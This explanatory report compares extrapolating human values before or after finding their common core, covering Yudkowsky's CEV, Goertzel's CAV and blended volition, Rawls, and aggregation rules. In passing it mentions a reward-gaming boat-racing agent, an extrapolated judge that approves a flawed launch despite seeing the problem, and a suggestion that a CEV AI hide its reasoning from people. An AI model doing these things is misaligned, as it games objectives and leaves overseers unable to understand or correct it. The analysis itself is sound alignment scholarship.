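# Whether to Find the Common Core of Human Values Before or After Extrapolating Them

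## Extrapolating and aggregating values, and why their order can matter

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. The technical part is finding out how to reliably give a machine any goal at all. The other part is choosing the goal, which Gabriel (2020) calls the normative part of the problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. He asks whether anyone can settle it without some people imposing their views on everyone else.

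One approach to choosing an AI's goal is for its builders to have the AI work out what people want and make that its target, rather than write down a list of moral principles. The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), an essay about what a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should try to do.

Any such proposal needs two operations. People want some things because of false beliefs, hasty thinking or motives they would disown if they noticed them, so the AI has to work out what they would want without those faults. This is called extrapolation, or idealisation. People also want different things, so the AI has to combine their wants into a single target, which is called aggregation. In some cases, the order of the two operations determines what the AI does.

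### Why neither operation is enough alone

Suppose an AI serves only one person. Gabriel notes a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers that it should not follow instructions extremely literally. King Midas's wish illustrates the danger, as does an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Following the person's intentions would be better, but those can also be mistaken, because people lack information about their own situation and reason badly about it. Yudkowsky's essay starts from this problem. As *Positive Alignment* (2026) retells the argument, people's current wishes are a poor target because people may well be confused, biased, ignorant, inconsistent and self-destructive. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes the remedy as moving from revealed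 preference, meaning whatever a person's choices show, to an idealised target.

With one person, extrapolation would finish the job. With eight billion it leaves eight billion idealised people, and nothing guarantees that they agree.

Aggregation has the opposite gap, since it combines what people want without correcting their mistakes. Current AI training already does a good deal of it. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describes how developers collect many people's judgments of a model's outputs and compress them into one numerical reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likens the formula used for this to a hidden ballot box. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes the preferences a technique happens to elicit from people, the preferences that bear on their own welfare, and their preferences about what is best overall.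 These can all differ, so adding up what people report may not match what is good for them.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces his central term with a story. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B.

Fred wants box A in the sense that he asked for it. In another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. Yudkowsky describes in several ways what goes wrong if a helper who knows where the diamond is simply hands over box A. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it, and will look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and box A was only his guess at it. He would also have chosen box B if he had known that the diamond was there. In this story the descriptions all point to the same box, which makes it a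 clean example. The last description is the one that generalises into a method for finding a person's volition, which is to work out what the person would choose if better informed.

Fred would need to learn only one fact to want box B. Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what code Fred would want a superintelligence to have. Fred would need years of study before he could answer, and different possible future Freds would probably write different programs. Yudkowsky calls the gap between Fred's present self and his volition "distance". A volition is at short distance if Fred would readily agree with it once somebody explained it, at medium distance if he would need extended education and argument first, and at long distance if his present self would find it incomprehensible.

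Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, gives three directions in which to extrapolate a person: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, perhaps with some extra self-control. Someone bent on revenge against a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, and sincerely believes they do so out of goodness of heart, might stop after seeing a printout of their emotions that shows mostly bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

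In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, an alternative to CEV, Goertzel (2010) uses "volition" in the everyday sense of what a person chooses. In that sense, Fred's volition is box A. From here on, this report uses the word only in Yudkowsky's sense.

### Aggregation, coherence and the common core

An aggregation rule turns many people's values into one collective ranking, goal or decision. In an election, the choice of rule can change the winner even when nobody disputes the votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Nine voters put B first, eight put A first and six put C first. If the option with the most first places wins, B wins. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Under that rule, C is removed first,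 then B, and A wins.

CEV looks for coherence rather than ranking every option. Coherence is strong agreement between people that strong disagreement does not counter. It differs from a majority vote in that, in Yudkowsky's illustration, a minor and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. He also thinks it should be easier to block coherence than to create it. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, once extrapolated, might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, but not on pizza toppings. An AI following CEV would then prevent people from being turned into paperclips without intervening in their choice of toppings.

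Yudkowsky defines coherence as a relation between *extrapolated* volitions, so under his definition extrapolation has to come before any search for coherence. To compare the two orders fairly, coherence also has to include agreement between people's present values.

The common core of a population's values is then the part its members agree on. A looser version, closer to Goertzel's, is the consistent set of values nearest to everyone's, even if no one holds exactly that set.

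Write E for extrapolation and C for the operation that finds the common core. As usual with such notation, the operation on the inside happens first:

- Extrapolate-first is C(E(values)). The AI idealises each person's values separately and then looks for agreement among the results.
- Core-first is E(C(values)). The AI finds what people agree on now and then idealises only that.

C(E(values)) applies E to each real person separately, with all their beliefs and reasons, while E(C(values)) applies E once, to a set of values that may not belong to any particular person. Two operations commute when doing them in either order gives the same result, as adding 3 and adding 5 do. Whether E and C commute depends on the population and on how one defines the two operations, and a small example is enough to show that they sometimes don't.

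### The dam and the wells

In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben live on the same river. Ana wants the water high because she runs a boat on it. Ben wants it low because his field floods. Somebody proposes a dam, and both support it because Ana believes it will raise the river and Ben believes it will lower it. In fact, it will raise the river.

When the AI extrapolates first, it works out what Ana and Ben would each want if they knew what the dam does. Ana would still back it, but Ben would now oppose it. They would no longer agree, so the AI does not build the dam.

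Under core-first, the AI begins with what the two agree on today. They disagree about the river's level, so their wishes about it drop out. They agree about the dam, so it goes into the core. The idealising step then adds the fact that the dam raises the river, but the core no longer contains any wish about the river's level that this fact could affect, so the dam stays in the core and Ben's field floods. This is spurious agreement, in which people back the same action only because they hold conflicting beliefs about its effects.

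Now suppose the village needs a well. Ana and Ben both want clean water, but Ana backs a site to the north and Ben a site to the south. Only the northern site has clean water. Under extrapolate-first, we give both of them the facts, find that both now back the northern site, and dig there. Under core-first, we find no site that both back today, so no site enters the core and there is no choice of site to idealise. Ana and Ben have latent agreement, which is absent now but would appear if people were better informed or more reflective.

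Taking one proposal at a time, there are four possibilities.

| | Both back it after extrapolation | They do not both back it after extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| **Both back it now** | *Lasting agreement:* having clean water. Both orders adopt it. | *Spurious agreement:* the dam. Core-first adopts it and extrapolate-first does not. |
| **They do not both back it now** | *Latent agreement:* the northern well. Extrapolate-first adopts it and core-first does not. | *Lasting disagreement:* keeping the river high. Neither order adopts it. |

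The two orders give different results in two of the cells. Core-first leads to an action in the dam case that Ben would have stopped had he understood it, and it misses one in the well case that both of them would have welcomed.

Yudkowsky discusses cases like the well when he explains why people's volitions might cohere. He lists different guesses about simple questions of fact as one source of present disagreement, and infers that knowing more would increase coherence. He is right about the well, but knowing more can also destroy an agreement, as in the case of the dam. More information could therefore increase or decrease coherence in a given population.

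The example assumes that the core contains only the proposals both people back as they stand. A core-first procedure could instead be based on the purposes behind the proposals. The two people disagree about the wells but both want clean water, so the core would include clean water, and the procedure could get from there to the northern site. They agree on the dam but for opposite purposes, so the dam would be left out. In this small case, the procedure would match extrapolate-first on both questions. The dispute about order is therefore partly a dispute about what counts as a value when drawing the core.

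### Conflict inside one person

Ana and Ben conflict with each other, but a person can also conflict with himself. Yudkowsky calls this muddle, and his example is someone who would not want a banana if he got one tomorrow but would complain indignantly if he didn't. An example on Arbital is a diner with circular preferences, who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. In another example from Yudkowsky's essay, Fred decides to murder Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody needs to stop him, but Fred actually hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. An extrapolated Fred whose hatred has faded is horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

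In each of these cases, there is somebody to ask. One could explain to the diner that the preferences are circular and see what the diner then wants. One could, at least in imagination, show Fred his own motives. The answer might vary with how one puts the question, but it would be the person's own. Ana and Ben have no shared mind to consult. For two people who both ask for juice when the helper can bring only one kind, Arbital's advice is to bring a kind they would both like. If none exists, the helper should find one that one of them likes and the other is lukewarm about, and flip a coin or do something similar to decide who wins. This is a rule for treating two people fairly, and neither of them need have reached it through self-knowledge.

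The literature sometimes uses the word "coherent" for both problems. In a remark reproduced on the Alignment Forum's page about CEV, Yudkowsky applies it to a single person, saying that an AI run on an extrapolated human should act only on the coherent parts. The two problems also affect each other, since on his account a muddled opponent does less to block an agreement than a clear-headed one. But the question of which step should come first is about conflict between people, and it would arise even if every individual were perfectly consistent. In the story of the dam, Ana and Ben need not be confused about anything except what dams do.

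There is little explicit argument about the order. Yudkowsky mentions in passing that an AI whose first attempt at CEV found no coherence might try the other of "two possible orders of evaluation", but he doesn't say what the two are. His definition of coherence implies the extrapolate-first order, in which the AI idealises each person and then acts where the idealised people agree. In the core-first order, the AI constructs humanity's coherent volition from present values and idealises only that. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a short forum post, favours this order on the ground that coherence gets harder the further one extrapolates. A third position drops the strict sequence. The AI either extrapolates people together, so that they influence one another as they learn, or alternates between idealising a little and looking for agreement.

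## Extrapolating each person first, then looking for agreement

CEV extrapolates first, because it looks for coherence between "extrapolated individual volitions". Yudkowsky doesn't defend this order against the alternative, but his essay describes a procedure and some measures of how far to trust the result, and these provide much of the case for extrapolating first.

### How the procedure runs

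The AI starts with a model of each person's mind, as detailed as the job needs. Yudkowsky explains the model's purpose by imagining upgrades to a real mind, such as adding knowledge, having the person think for a year, or seeing what their opinions become after fifty years of growing up. The AI predicts the results of such upgrades without carrying them out, so a person's volition becomes a question of fact about which the AI can be more or less certain.

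In his summary of CEV, the AI should act on what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. Fred's diamond is an example of knowing more. The example of thinking faster is someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see and prefer a simpler method after another week's thought. Fred's plan to murder Steve falls under being more the person he wishes he were. Growing up farther together involves predicting how people would influence one another, which fits awkwardly with idealising them one at a time.

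A person also gets some say over what the AI extrapolates. Before extrapolating Fred's volition, the AI checks whether he wants a given desire included in it. If Fred gets a thrill from shoplifting, for instance, he may want the AI to ignore the thrill rather than give it a small weight.

Extrapolating a person often doesn't produce one clear wish, so besides distance and muddle, Yudkowsky measures spread, which is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. A person might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30% chance of wanting one. Idealising can increase spread, because if someone is unsure what kind of person to become, that uncertainty carries over into every decision that depends on it. It can also reduce spread. Someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. Yudkowsky calls all three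 measures ad hoc and expects to replace them.

The AI looks for coherence only after extrapolating each person. Agreement counts if the people who agree are unmuddled and unspread on that matter, and it counts for more when they have strong feelings or a settled philosophy behind it. There is no formula for deciding whether agreement counts or how much.

The AI could also stop after extrapolation and give each person what their extrapolated self would want. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a good eventual outcome but a bad starting point, because somebody has to write the rules for how individuals affect one another and who counts as an individual, and under this scheme no combination of volitions could ever change those rules. A collective process could later be replaced by an individual one, but not the reverse.

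### Less agreement to forbid than to command

The amount of agreement the AI needs depends on what it is going to do. It needs a lot to steer humanity into one narrow future, and much less to rule one out. Distance, muddle and spread also weaken an instruction to do something faster than they weaken an instruction not to do it.

Yudkowsky supposes there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody alive could follow. He thinks this would probably justify stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, but he doesn't think it would justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake.

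The northern well from the previous section is an easier case. Ana and Ben would both agree to it if somebody gave them the facts today, so the distance is short, nobody objects and the AI can dig. If the results are too chaotic to read, the AI is supposed to leave the problem pending rather than guess, and then call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

### Complications in the 2004 text

Yudkowsky changed his mind about part of this two days after writing it, and left both versions in the essay. He decided that he had confused describing a pleasant world run according to CEV with describing an "initial dynamic", the process an AI starts with, whose main task is to work out what process people would want in its place. Strict requirements for agreement suit the pleasant world but can get in the way of the initial dynamic. If people must compromise on every change, including changes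 to the requirement to compromise, they may never get far from what the programmers first wrote.

He therefore demoted the rules about coherence and influence to "auxiliary dynamics", which the initial process may include only if they don't create this sort of inertia. This makes the weighting optional, including the rule that a prohibition needs less agreement than a command. He still seems to extrapolate each person before looking for agreement, since he later says that deciding how the AI should judge wisdom would take a majority vote of extrapolated volitions.

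Extrapolating a person's values also risks circularity. Suppose we want to know what Fred would count as wisdom if he were wiser. We can't answer without already having a definition of wisdom. Yudkowsky says the order of evaluation "cannot be recursive" in this way, but it can "iterate into a steady state". We first ask what Fred would count as wisdom if he knew more and thought faster. We then ask what that improved Fred would count as wisdom, and so on, keeping track of the growing distance from the real Fred. In the notation used earlier, the AI applies E repeatedly until it reaches values v for which E(v) = v.

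This gives extrapolation a stopping point, if one exists. It may not be unique, since Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions of volition could lead to different self-consistent endpoints. He was also still working out how to avoid an infinite regress, because the AI looks ahead to what people will come to value while its own actions help shape those values.

The AI can approximate the result without simulating billions of lives one by one. Yudkowsky says he describes individual minds because they define what he wants to approximate. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposal after a perfect extrapolation, while being much less sure about any particular person. So CEV defines the right answer by extrapolating each person first, but a machine would not necessarily compute it that way.

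If the AI finds no agreement, he accepts that humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense. He would let the AI try other definitions of "want", provided that it tries only a few, settles for one that works rather than searching for the best, and never manufactures agreement. Arbital warns that if this takes a dozen tries, the definition that finally passes is probably the first whose flaws are hidden, rather than the first without flaws.

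### Conflicts that extrapolation leaves behind

Arbital's later statement of CEV keeps this order and makes it more explicit. It uses "want*" for what a person would want after extrapolation. The AI does what existing people would want*, to the extent that most of them would predictably want* the same things. It is also more cautious about timing, treating CEV as a possible target for a project's second advanced AI, after a more limited one has dealt with the immediate danger.

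One appealing way to divide the work is to have extrapolation settle the conflicts within each person and coherence deal only with conflicts between people. Suppose someone values the feeling of heat in the mouth and has never noticed that chillies and hot soup produce it in different ways. Once they learn this, they might go on valuing spiciness, or temperature, or both, or neither. The choice is theirs, and on this view the AI should find out what they would choose before comparing them with anyone else.

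That describes the aim well, but Yudkowsky's definition allows for cases where the AI falls short of it. The definition discounts muddled opposition, which would be pointless if extrapolated people were never muddled. In the Alignment Forum remark about running an AI on one extrapolated human, Yudkowsky also allows that the person's values may have more than one end point. He wants the AI to keep acceptable options open in that case rather than choose for the person. Some inner conflict can therefore reach the aggregation step, so the aggregation rule has to handle it.

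### Other schemes with the same order

Vallinder's *Preferences*, an undated plan for a dissertation at Lund University, divides the problem into three questions: how to determine people's current preferences, how to extrapolate them to the preferences people would have with full information, and how to aggregate these informed preferences across a group. The third question arises only if the informed preferences still conflict.

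The outline includes a section on matching extrapolation methods with aggregation methods, because some ways of extrapolating people leave them closer together than others. Vallinder planned to ask whether any single aggregation procedure would work for all of them. Among the 23 voters in the previous section, B won when the most first places decided the result, and A won under instant runoff. If learning more had led twelve of the voters to put A first, A would have won under both rules. The closer an extrapolation method brings people together, the less the outcome depends on whoever picks the aggregation rule. The document is only a plan, so it has no results on which methods work well together.

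Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, applies this order to much more ordinary systems, such as those that recommend videos or moderate hate speech. He splits the work between five imaginary characters, one of whom, Charlie, scores how desirable each possible state of the world is. Charlie can begin with people's choices between pairs of options. In one standard model, each option i has a hidden value θᵢ for a person, who chooses i over j with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). The person is equally likely to choose either option when their values are equal, and more likely to choose i the further its value rises above j's.

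This recovers what people choose, but Hoang thinks their current preferences are almost surely not the right target. Someone may prefer a cat video but wish they preferred a mathematics video. He calls working out what people wish they preferred "volition learning", and considers it mostly a problem of predicting what a better-informed, more thoughtful version of the person would say. His one concrete suggestion is to assume that what people say when asked is closer to their volitions than what their behaviour implies. He adds that researchers have mostly neglected the problem.

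Charlie then combines the results in what Hoang calls a virtual democracy of "our better selves' volitions". One rule Hoang finds promising gives each state of the world the median of everyone's scores for it. But he points out that one person's score of 5 may not mean the same as another's, and removing people's biases doesn't fix that.

A more mathematical version of this order makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose the AI turns each person's values into a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. It puts the person's values into a common form, finds where they conflict, resolves the conflicts as the person would, and restates the results in more general terms, so that liking pizza and seafood might become liking tasty food. If everyone ended up with the same function, there would be nothing left to combine. Otherwise, the AI could add or multiply the functions.

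| Outcome | First person | Second person | Sum | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Y | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |

Adding leads to X, and multiplying leads to Y. Multiplying is attractive because a very good result for one person can't as easily make up for a very poor one for someone else.

However, both rules depend on how we measure each person's utility. As Hoang notes, von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard theory of utility fixes a person's numbers only up to a choice of unit and zero point. If we multiply the second person's numbers by 3, the sums become 13 and 17, so adding now picks Y. The products become 30 and 60, so multiplying still picks Y. If we instead add 10 to the second person's original numbers, the products become 110 and 70, and multiplying switches to X. Neither change affects what the two people want. Even if we knew perfectly what each of them would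 want on reflection, we wouldn't know which scale to use, so whoever designs the aggregation rule must still make a choice about fairness after extrapolating.

### The case for idealising first

The best argument for this order is that the AI can correct people's errors while it still knows which of their views depend on them. Ben backs the dam because he thinks it will lower the river. As long as the AI has a model of Ben, it can see that this belief supports his vote and work out how he would vote without it. A tally of votes records only that he was in favour.

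An example on Arbital extends the argument to people who can't agree on the facts. One scientist thinks the electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and another thinks it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither wants the other's figure programmed into an AI, and neither would accept 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ as a compromise. But both might agree to have the AI work out the mass from the evidence. In the same way, people with opposed values might agree today on how to extrapolate everyone's values, even though they would never agree on a list of goals.

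The analogy is weaker for values, because there is only one electron mass to discover, whereas two people's extrapolated values may differ. Arbital acknowledges this, and also that such a deal is easier to make before anyone has seen the answer. The analogy shows that extrapolation can be a fair procedure to agree on, but not that it will produce agreement.

Moral growth is another argument for extrapolating first. Yudkowsky points out that people still living remember when black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and he expects that some practices that seem harmless to us will later look like crimes. A similar example on Arbital imagines ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence with their own values and telling it to pursue glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky tests his position by asking what he would tell al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely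 wanted not to ruin the future. He would tell them not to trust their present selves, and he thinks they would say the same to him.

Core-first leaves room for moral growth, since it idealises the core after finding it, but by then it has only the shared values to work with. In a society where nearly every free person approves of slavery and the slaves don't, opposition to slavery isn't common ground, so it stays out of the core. Idealising the core might still lead to opposition to slavery, if the free people's agreed values include some sympathy or fairness that counts against slavery once they think it through. Extrapolate-first doesn't need to rely on this, because it also extrapolates the slaves, with all their reasons. How much of an advantage this is depends on how far people's moral growth would rely on values they don't share today.

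### Could anyone check the result?

If extrapolation works as intended, it will sometimes produce results that people today don't recognise as their own. Hoang expects our better selves to want some things that we would find repellent, and us to react badly even though the disagreement is with ourselves. He leaves open how to bring someone round quickly to a judgment they would eventually embrace, which he thinks is more a question for psychology than for computer science.

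Distance is a partial answer. Somebody can explain a short-distance volition to Fred and see whether he agrees. Yudkowsky thinks a helpful friend in everyday life should go no further than that, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too fond of interfering for others' good. At long distance, the present Fred couldn't check anything, but by then the extrapolation has little power to command and can mostly only forbid.

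That last rule would reassure Fred more if it were a fixed part of CEV, but it is one of those that became optional. A prohibition can also be drastic. Yudkowsky suggests that sending children to school is one of the practices that might one day horrify us, and an AI that put a stop to schools would not seem restrained to parents who couldn't follow its reasons. They might not hear the reasons either, since he guesses that an AI running CEV shouldn't argue with people or show them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. The AI also uses its own model of Fred to estimate the distance, so if the model is wrong, the estimate may be wrong too.

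The other safeguard is a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts on it and answers yes or no. In Arbital's example, the judge is a volunteer in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so the programmers learn only the answer. This secrecy is meant to keep them from adjusting the process until it gives a future they like, since Yudkowsky would let them stop the process but not steer it.

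It is hard to say what the judge should do with a shocking result. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad to see slavery gone, but he thinks most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. He says any good future will horrify us somewhere, and he doubts that he could answer ten of the hard cases correctly himself. Yet in Arbital's version, the Greeks who nobly refuse to look might find that they had made a mistake and end up as paperclips. A judge should be able to recognize that outcome as bad, but telling moral progress from moral disaster is much harder, and people would most want the judge's help there.

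*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on LessWrong, lists further ways for the safeguard to fail. The switch might not work, or people who are sure of their target might remove it. A careful team might disable it after repeated refusals, because they mistake these for a malfunction and a rival is about to launch something worse. The post is mainly about a judge who is himself the product of extrapolation. If the extrapolation method rests on a false assumption about what a human mind is, it could produce a mind that knows it doesn't really come from a human and so feels it has no right to veto a human project. That mind would approve the launch despite seeing the problem, which the living person it was meant to represent doesn't see.

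This scenario doesn't apply to the judge in the 2004 essay or the volunteer with the explosives, who are living people, but it does apply to another check described on Arbital, in which the AI extrapolates the project's contributors and uses the result to approve or reject everyone's CEV. If both extrapolations share a mistaken assumption, this check may not reveal it. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* also argues that there is no "objectively correct extrapolation distance", so an AI that stopped too early or went too far would have no reason to notice. The distance measure can show how far a volition lies from the present Fred, but somebody still has to decide how far the AI should extrapolate.

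## Finding the common core of present values first

An AI that works from people's present values doesn't have to decide how far to extrapolate them. Goertzel prefers this starting point in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (CAV), partly because he dislikes what extrapolation might do to him. He retells Yudkowsky's story of Fred and the murder with a marriage in place of the murder. Fred says he wants to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy, but he believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and he hopes one day to be free of lust. The AI looks into his mind, finds that Susie reminds him of his mother, and predicts that a Fred without this attraction would be disgusted by his earlier self. The AI should then leave the marriage out of Fred's volition, by the same reasoning that kept the murder out.

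Most readers are glad to see the murder ruled out, whatever Fred would think on reflection, because it has a victim. The same verdict on the marriage looks much more intrusive, since nobody is harmed. Goertzel would be extremely wary of any being that extrapolated him like this and then told him the result was what he really wanted. He also doubts that extrapolation has a single answer. An inconsistent Fred could turn into many different Freds, depending on what happens to him, and the present Fred might not accept any of them as himself.

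### How CAV works

CAV treats a person's goals and beliefs as one set, because a goal's meaning often depends on the beliefs behind it. Ben's support for the dam makes little sense without his belief that it will lower the river. A person can hold several such sets, each to some degree, and a set may contradict itself.

The AI then needs a measure of the distance between any two sets. People may disagree about that as well, for example over whether two neighbours with the same religion and opposite politics are close or far apart. Goertzel expects people to differ less over distance than over goals and beliefs. As a refinement, the AI could look for a simple measure that is close on average to the ones people use. That requires a way to compare measures, and he thinks going any further would be overkill.

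Next, the AI searches for a set that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the sets people hold, and evidence for the beliefs it contains. These criteria conflict. An empty set is consistent and compact but resembles nobody's values, while a set that reproduced everyone's opinions would be long and full of contradictions. The AI could weight the criteria, or it could look for a Pareto optimum, meaning a set that no alternative beats on one criterion without doing worse on another. There are usually many Pareto optima, so it would still need a way to choose among them.

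The evidence criterion has a little of the effect of extrapolation, since it favours true beliefs. Goertzel deliberately keeps this bias weak, so that it doesn't always override people's attitudes. He thinks it is hard to predict how someone who has built their life around a false belief would react to the truth, partly because their reaction depends on how the people around them react. In the dam example, the criterion might remove Ben's false belief from the summary. The dam could still stay in, because the AI scores whole sets and doesn't predict what Ben would say if he found out his belief was false. CAV therefore doesn't guarantee that spurious agreement will be excluded.

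"Similar on average" also needs a definition, and the choice of definition can change the result. Suppose three people's views on a question lie on a line, two at 0 and one at 9. The AI could pick the point x that minimises the sum of everyone's distances from it, each raised to some power p. For p greater than 1, x = 9 / (1 + 2^(1/(p−1))).

| What the AI minimises | Point it picks |
|---|---:|
| Total distance (p = 1) | 0 |
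| Total squared distance (p = 2) | 3 |
| Total cubed distance (p = 3) | about 3.7 |
| The largest single distance | 4.5 |

With p = 1, the two people who agree get exactly what they want. Higher powers give more weight to whoever is furthest away, and the result is a point that nobody prefers. They also let people pull the result toward themselves by exaggerating. If the third person claims to be at 90, the result for p = 1 is still 0, but the result for p = 2 moves from 3 to 30.

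Goertzel lists half a dozen such choices and considers them an advantage. He sees CAV as a way to produce a family of reasonable goal systems, and expects people to argue about which settings to use. He suspects that CEV would have just as many settings if anybody specified it as precisely, and that one of them might determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie. He is probably right, since adding and multiplying people's utilities gave different answers even after perfect extrapolation. The need for such choices therefore doesn't favour either order.

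### Staying close to where people started

Goertzel has a technical reason for searching directly for a nearby consistent set. In experiments with a probabilistic reasoning system called PLN, he began with a set of inconsistent beliefs and replaced them one at a time with beliefs that fitted the others better. Sometimes the result was very far from the original set, even though a consistent set existed fairly close to it.

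For example, suppose someone believes that the road is closed today, that the bus along that road is running, that Ben will take the bus to work, and that a meeting that needs Ben will go ahead. Only the first two beliefs conflict. If we change the first and say that the road is open, everything fits. But if we start by deciding that the bus isn't running, we must then conclude that Ben won't get to work and that the meeting won't happen. Each change is sensible, but we end up changing three beliefs when one would have been enough.

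Goertzel concedes that his experiments don't do quite what CEV does, and he reports no numbers. They are better evidence about search methods than about extrapolation. Ending up far from the start is a failure if the aim is to find the nearest consistent set. Yudkowsky doesn't have that aim, since he thinks people's present values may contain serious mistakes, and correcting those may require a large change. Still, the finding suggests that an extrapolated person may have moved a long way because of the order in which the AI made its corrections, rather than because of anything the person would have learned.

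His other reason is that growing past one's illusions is part of being human. He would rather Fred discover for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way than have an AI work it out and arrange the world accordingly. CAV would summarise humanity and then "evolve along with humanity". Goertzel accepts that CAV would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side than CEV would.

CAV therefore replaces extrapolation rather than postponing it. In the notation used earlier, CAV is C(values), which the AI recomputes as the values change. The core-first order is E(C(values)), but Goertzel never proposes extrapolating the result of C.

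The forum post *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* favours finding a core first and then idealising it, on the grounds that agreement gets harder to find the further one extrapolates. This is a reason to look for agreement early, but it doesn't explain how to idealise a core once we have one.

### From averages to blends

Two years later, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) renamed the idea "coherent blended volition" in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, because people kept taking CAV to mean an average of everyone's views. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) A blend keeps the most important parts of different views and combines them into something new. For Ana and Ben, the average is a river at a middling level that suits neither the boat nor the field, while a blend might be a low river with a deep basin for the boat.

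Everybody must also agree that a blend captures enough of the essence of their own view, a requirement that CAV lacks. Goertzel and Pitt's model is a method from the book *Solving Tough Problems*, and they credit this method with helping South Africans find a peaceful way out of apartheid. People with opposed views explore possible futures together in great detail. They get to know one another, and the concrete cases can free them from abstract ideas that had kept them apart. Sometimes they come up with something that nobody would have thought of alone.

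Goertzel and Pitt expect this process to involve many of the same kinds of extrapolation as CEV, but carried out by people using the internet instead of by a specialised program. So the blended version restores some of the reflection that CAV left out, in the same step as the search for agreement.

The main weakness of finding the common core first is that everyone must accept the result. A few dozen negotiators might manage this, but the requirement lets any one person veto the result, and among eight billion people somebody will. Goertzel and Pitt say that people sometimes have to agree to disagree, but an AI that needs a goal still has to do something in those cases.

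### Rawls and the shared ideas of a democracy

The philosopher John Rawls comes closer to following the full core-first order in his 1993 book *Political Liberalism*, although he was writing about justice, not AI. He asks how citizens can share principles of justice when they hold different religions and philosophies, and will continue to as long as they are free.

Rawls starts from ideas in the public culture of democratic societies. The central one is that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal citizens. To develop it, he imagines representatives who choose principles for their society without knowing the class, sex or religion of the people they represent. He then compares these principles with firm convictions, such as the belief that slavery is unjust, and revises either one until they agree, which he calls "reflective equilibrium". After that, he asks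 whether people with different outlooks could each accept the principles for their own reasons, which he calls an "overlapping consensus". For example, a believer might support religious freedom because faith has to be voluntary, and an atheist because the state should not teach religion.

Rawls explicitly rejects surveying existing doctrines and striking a balance between them, so he would not have liked CAV's search for the closest set. But he follows the same sequence as core-first, finding ideas that people already have in common and then reflecting on them.

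The method also has limits that matter for an AI that serves all of humanity. Rawls applies it to a society's constitution and to basic justice, not to everything people want. He starts from a democratic culture and doesn't try to accommodate doctrines that reject fair cooperation between equals. Such an AI couldn't assume that everyone shares his starting point.

### Negotiated norms and a fixed floor

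*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also relies on real agreement, but it proposes that people make the agreement instead of having an AI find it. Everyone with a stake in an AI system would negotiate norms for its particular role. A person might want a legal assistant to do whatever wins her friend's case and still think that a legal assistant shouldn't invent evidence. The first is her all-things-considered preference and the second is her judgment about what the role requires, and adding up preferences mixes the two.

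On this view, there would be many AI systems with different norms and no single goal for humanity. Agreement would be easier to reach, because people could agree on how a tutor or a medical assistant should behave without agreeing on what makes a good life. But this doesn't settle what one very powerful system should aim at, which is the question CEV and CAV are meant to answer.

*Position* objects that people with harmful values might negotiate those values into the norms. It proposes a fixed floor instead. An AI should be as competent as it can while remaining accurate, honest and lawful, even when violating these constraints would give better results. Above the floor, it can adapt to different cultures and values. Each part of the floor has a test that doesn't depend on approval. For accuracy, we can check whether events the AI gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. For honesty,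 we can check whether the confidence it expresses matches the probabilities it computes internally.

The floor is justified differently from a common core, though it may look like one. *Position* argues that accurate information, honest and competent help, and predictable rules are useful for almost any goal. It compares them to Rawls's primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which people have reason to want whatever else they want. If this is right, the floor would be justified even if people disagreed about it. The paper also appeals to agreement in places, as when it calls the floor an anchor to the most universal human values, but its main argument doesn't depend on agreement.

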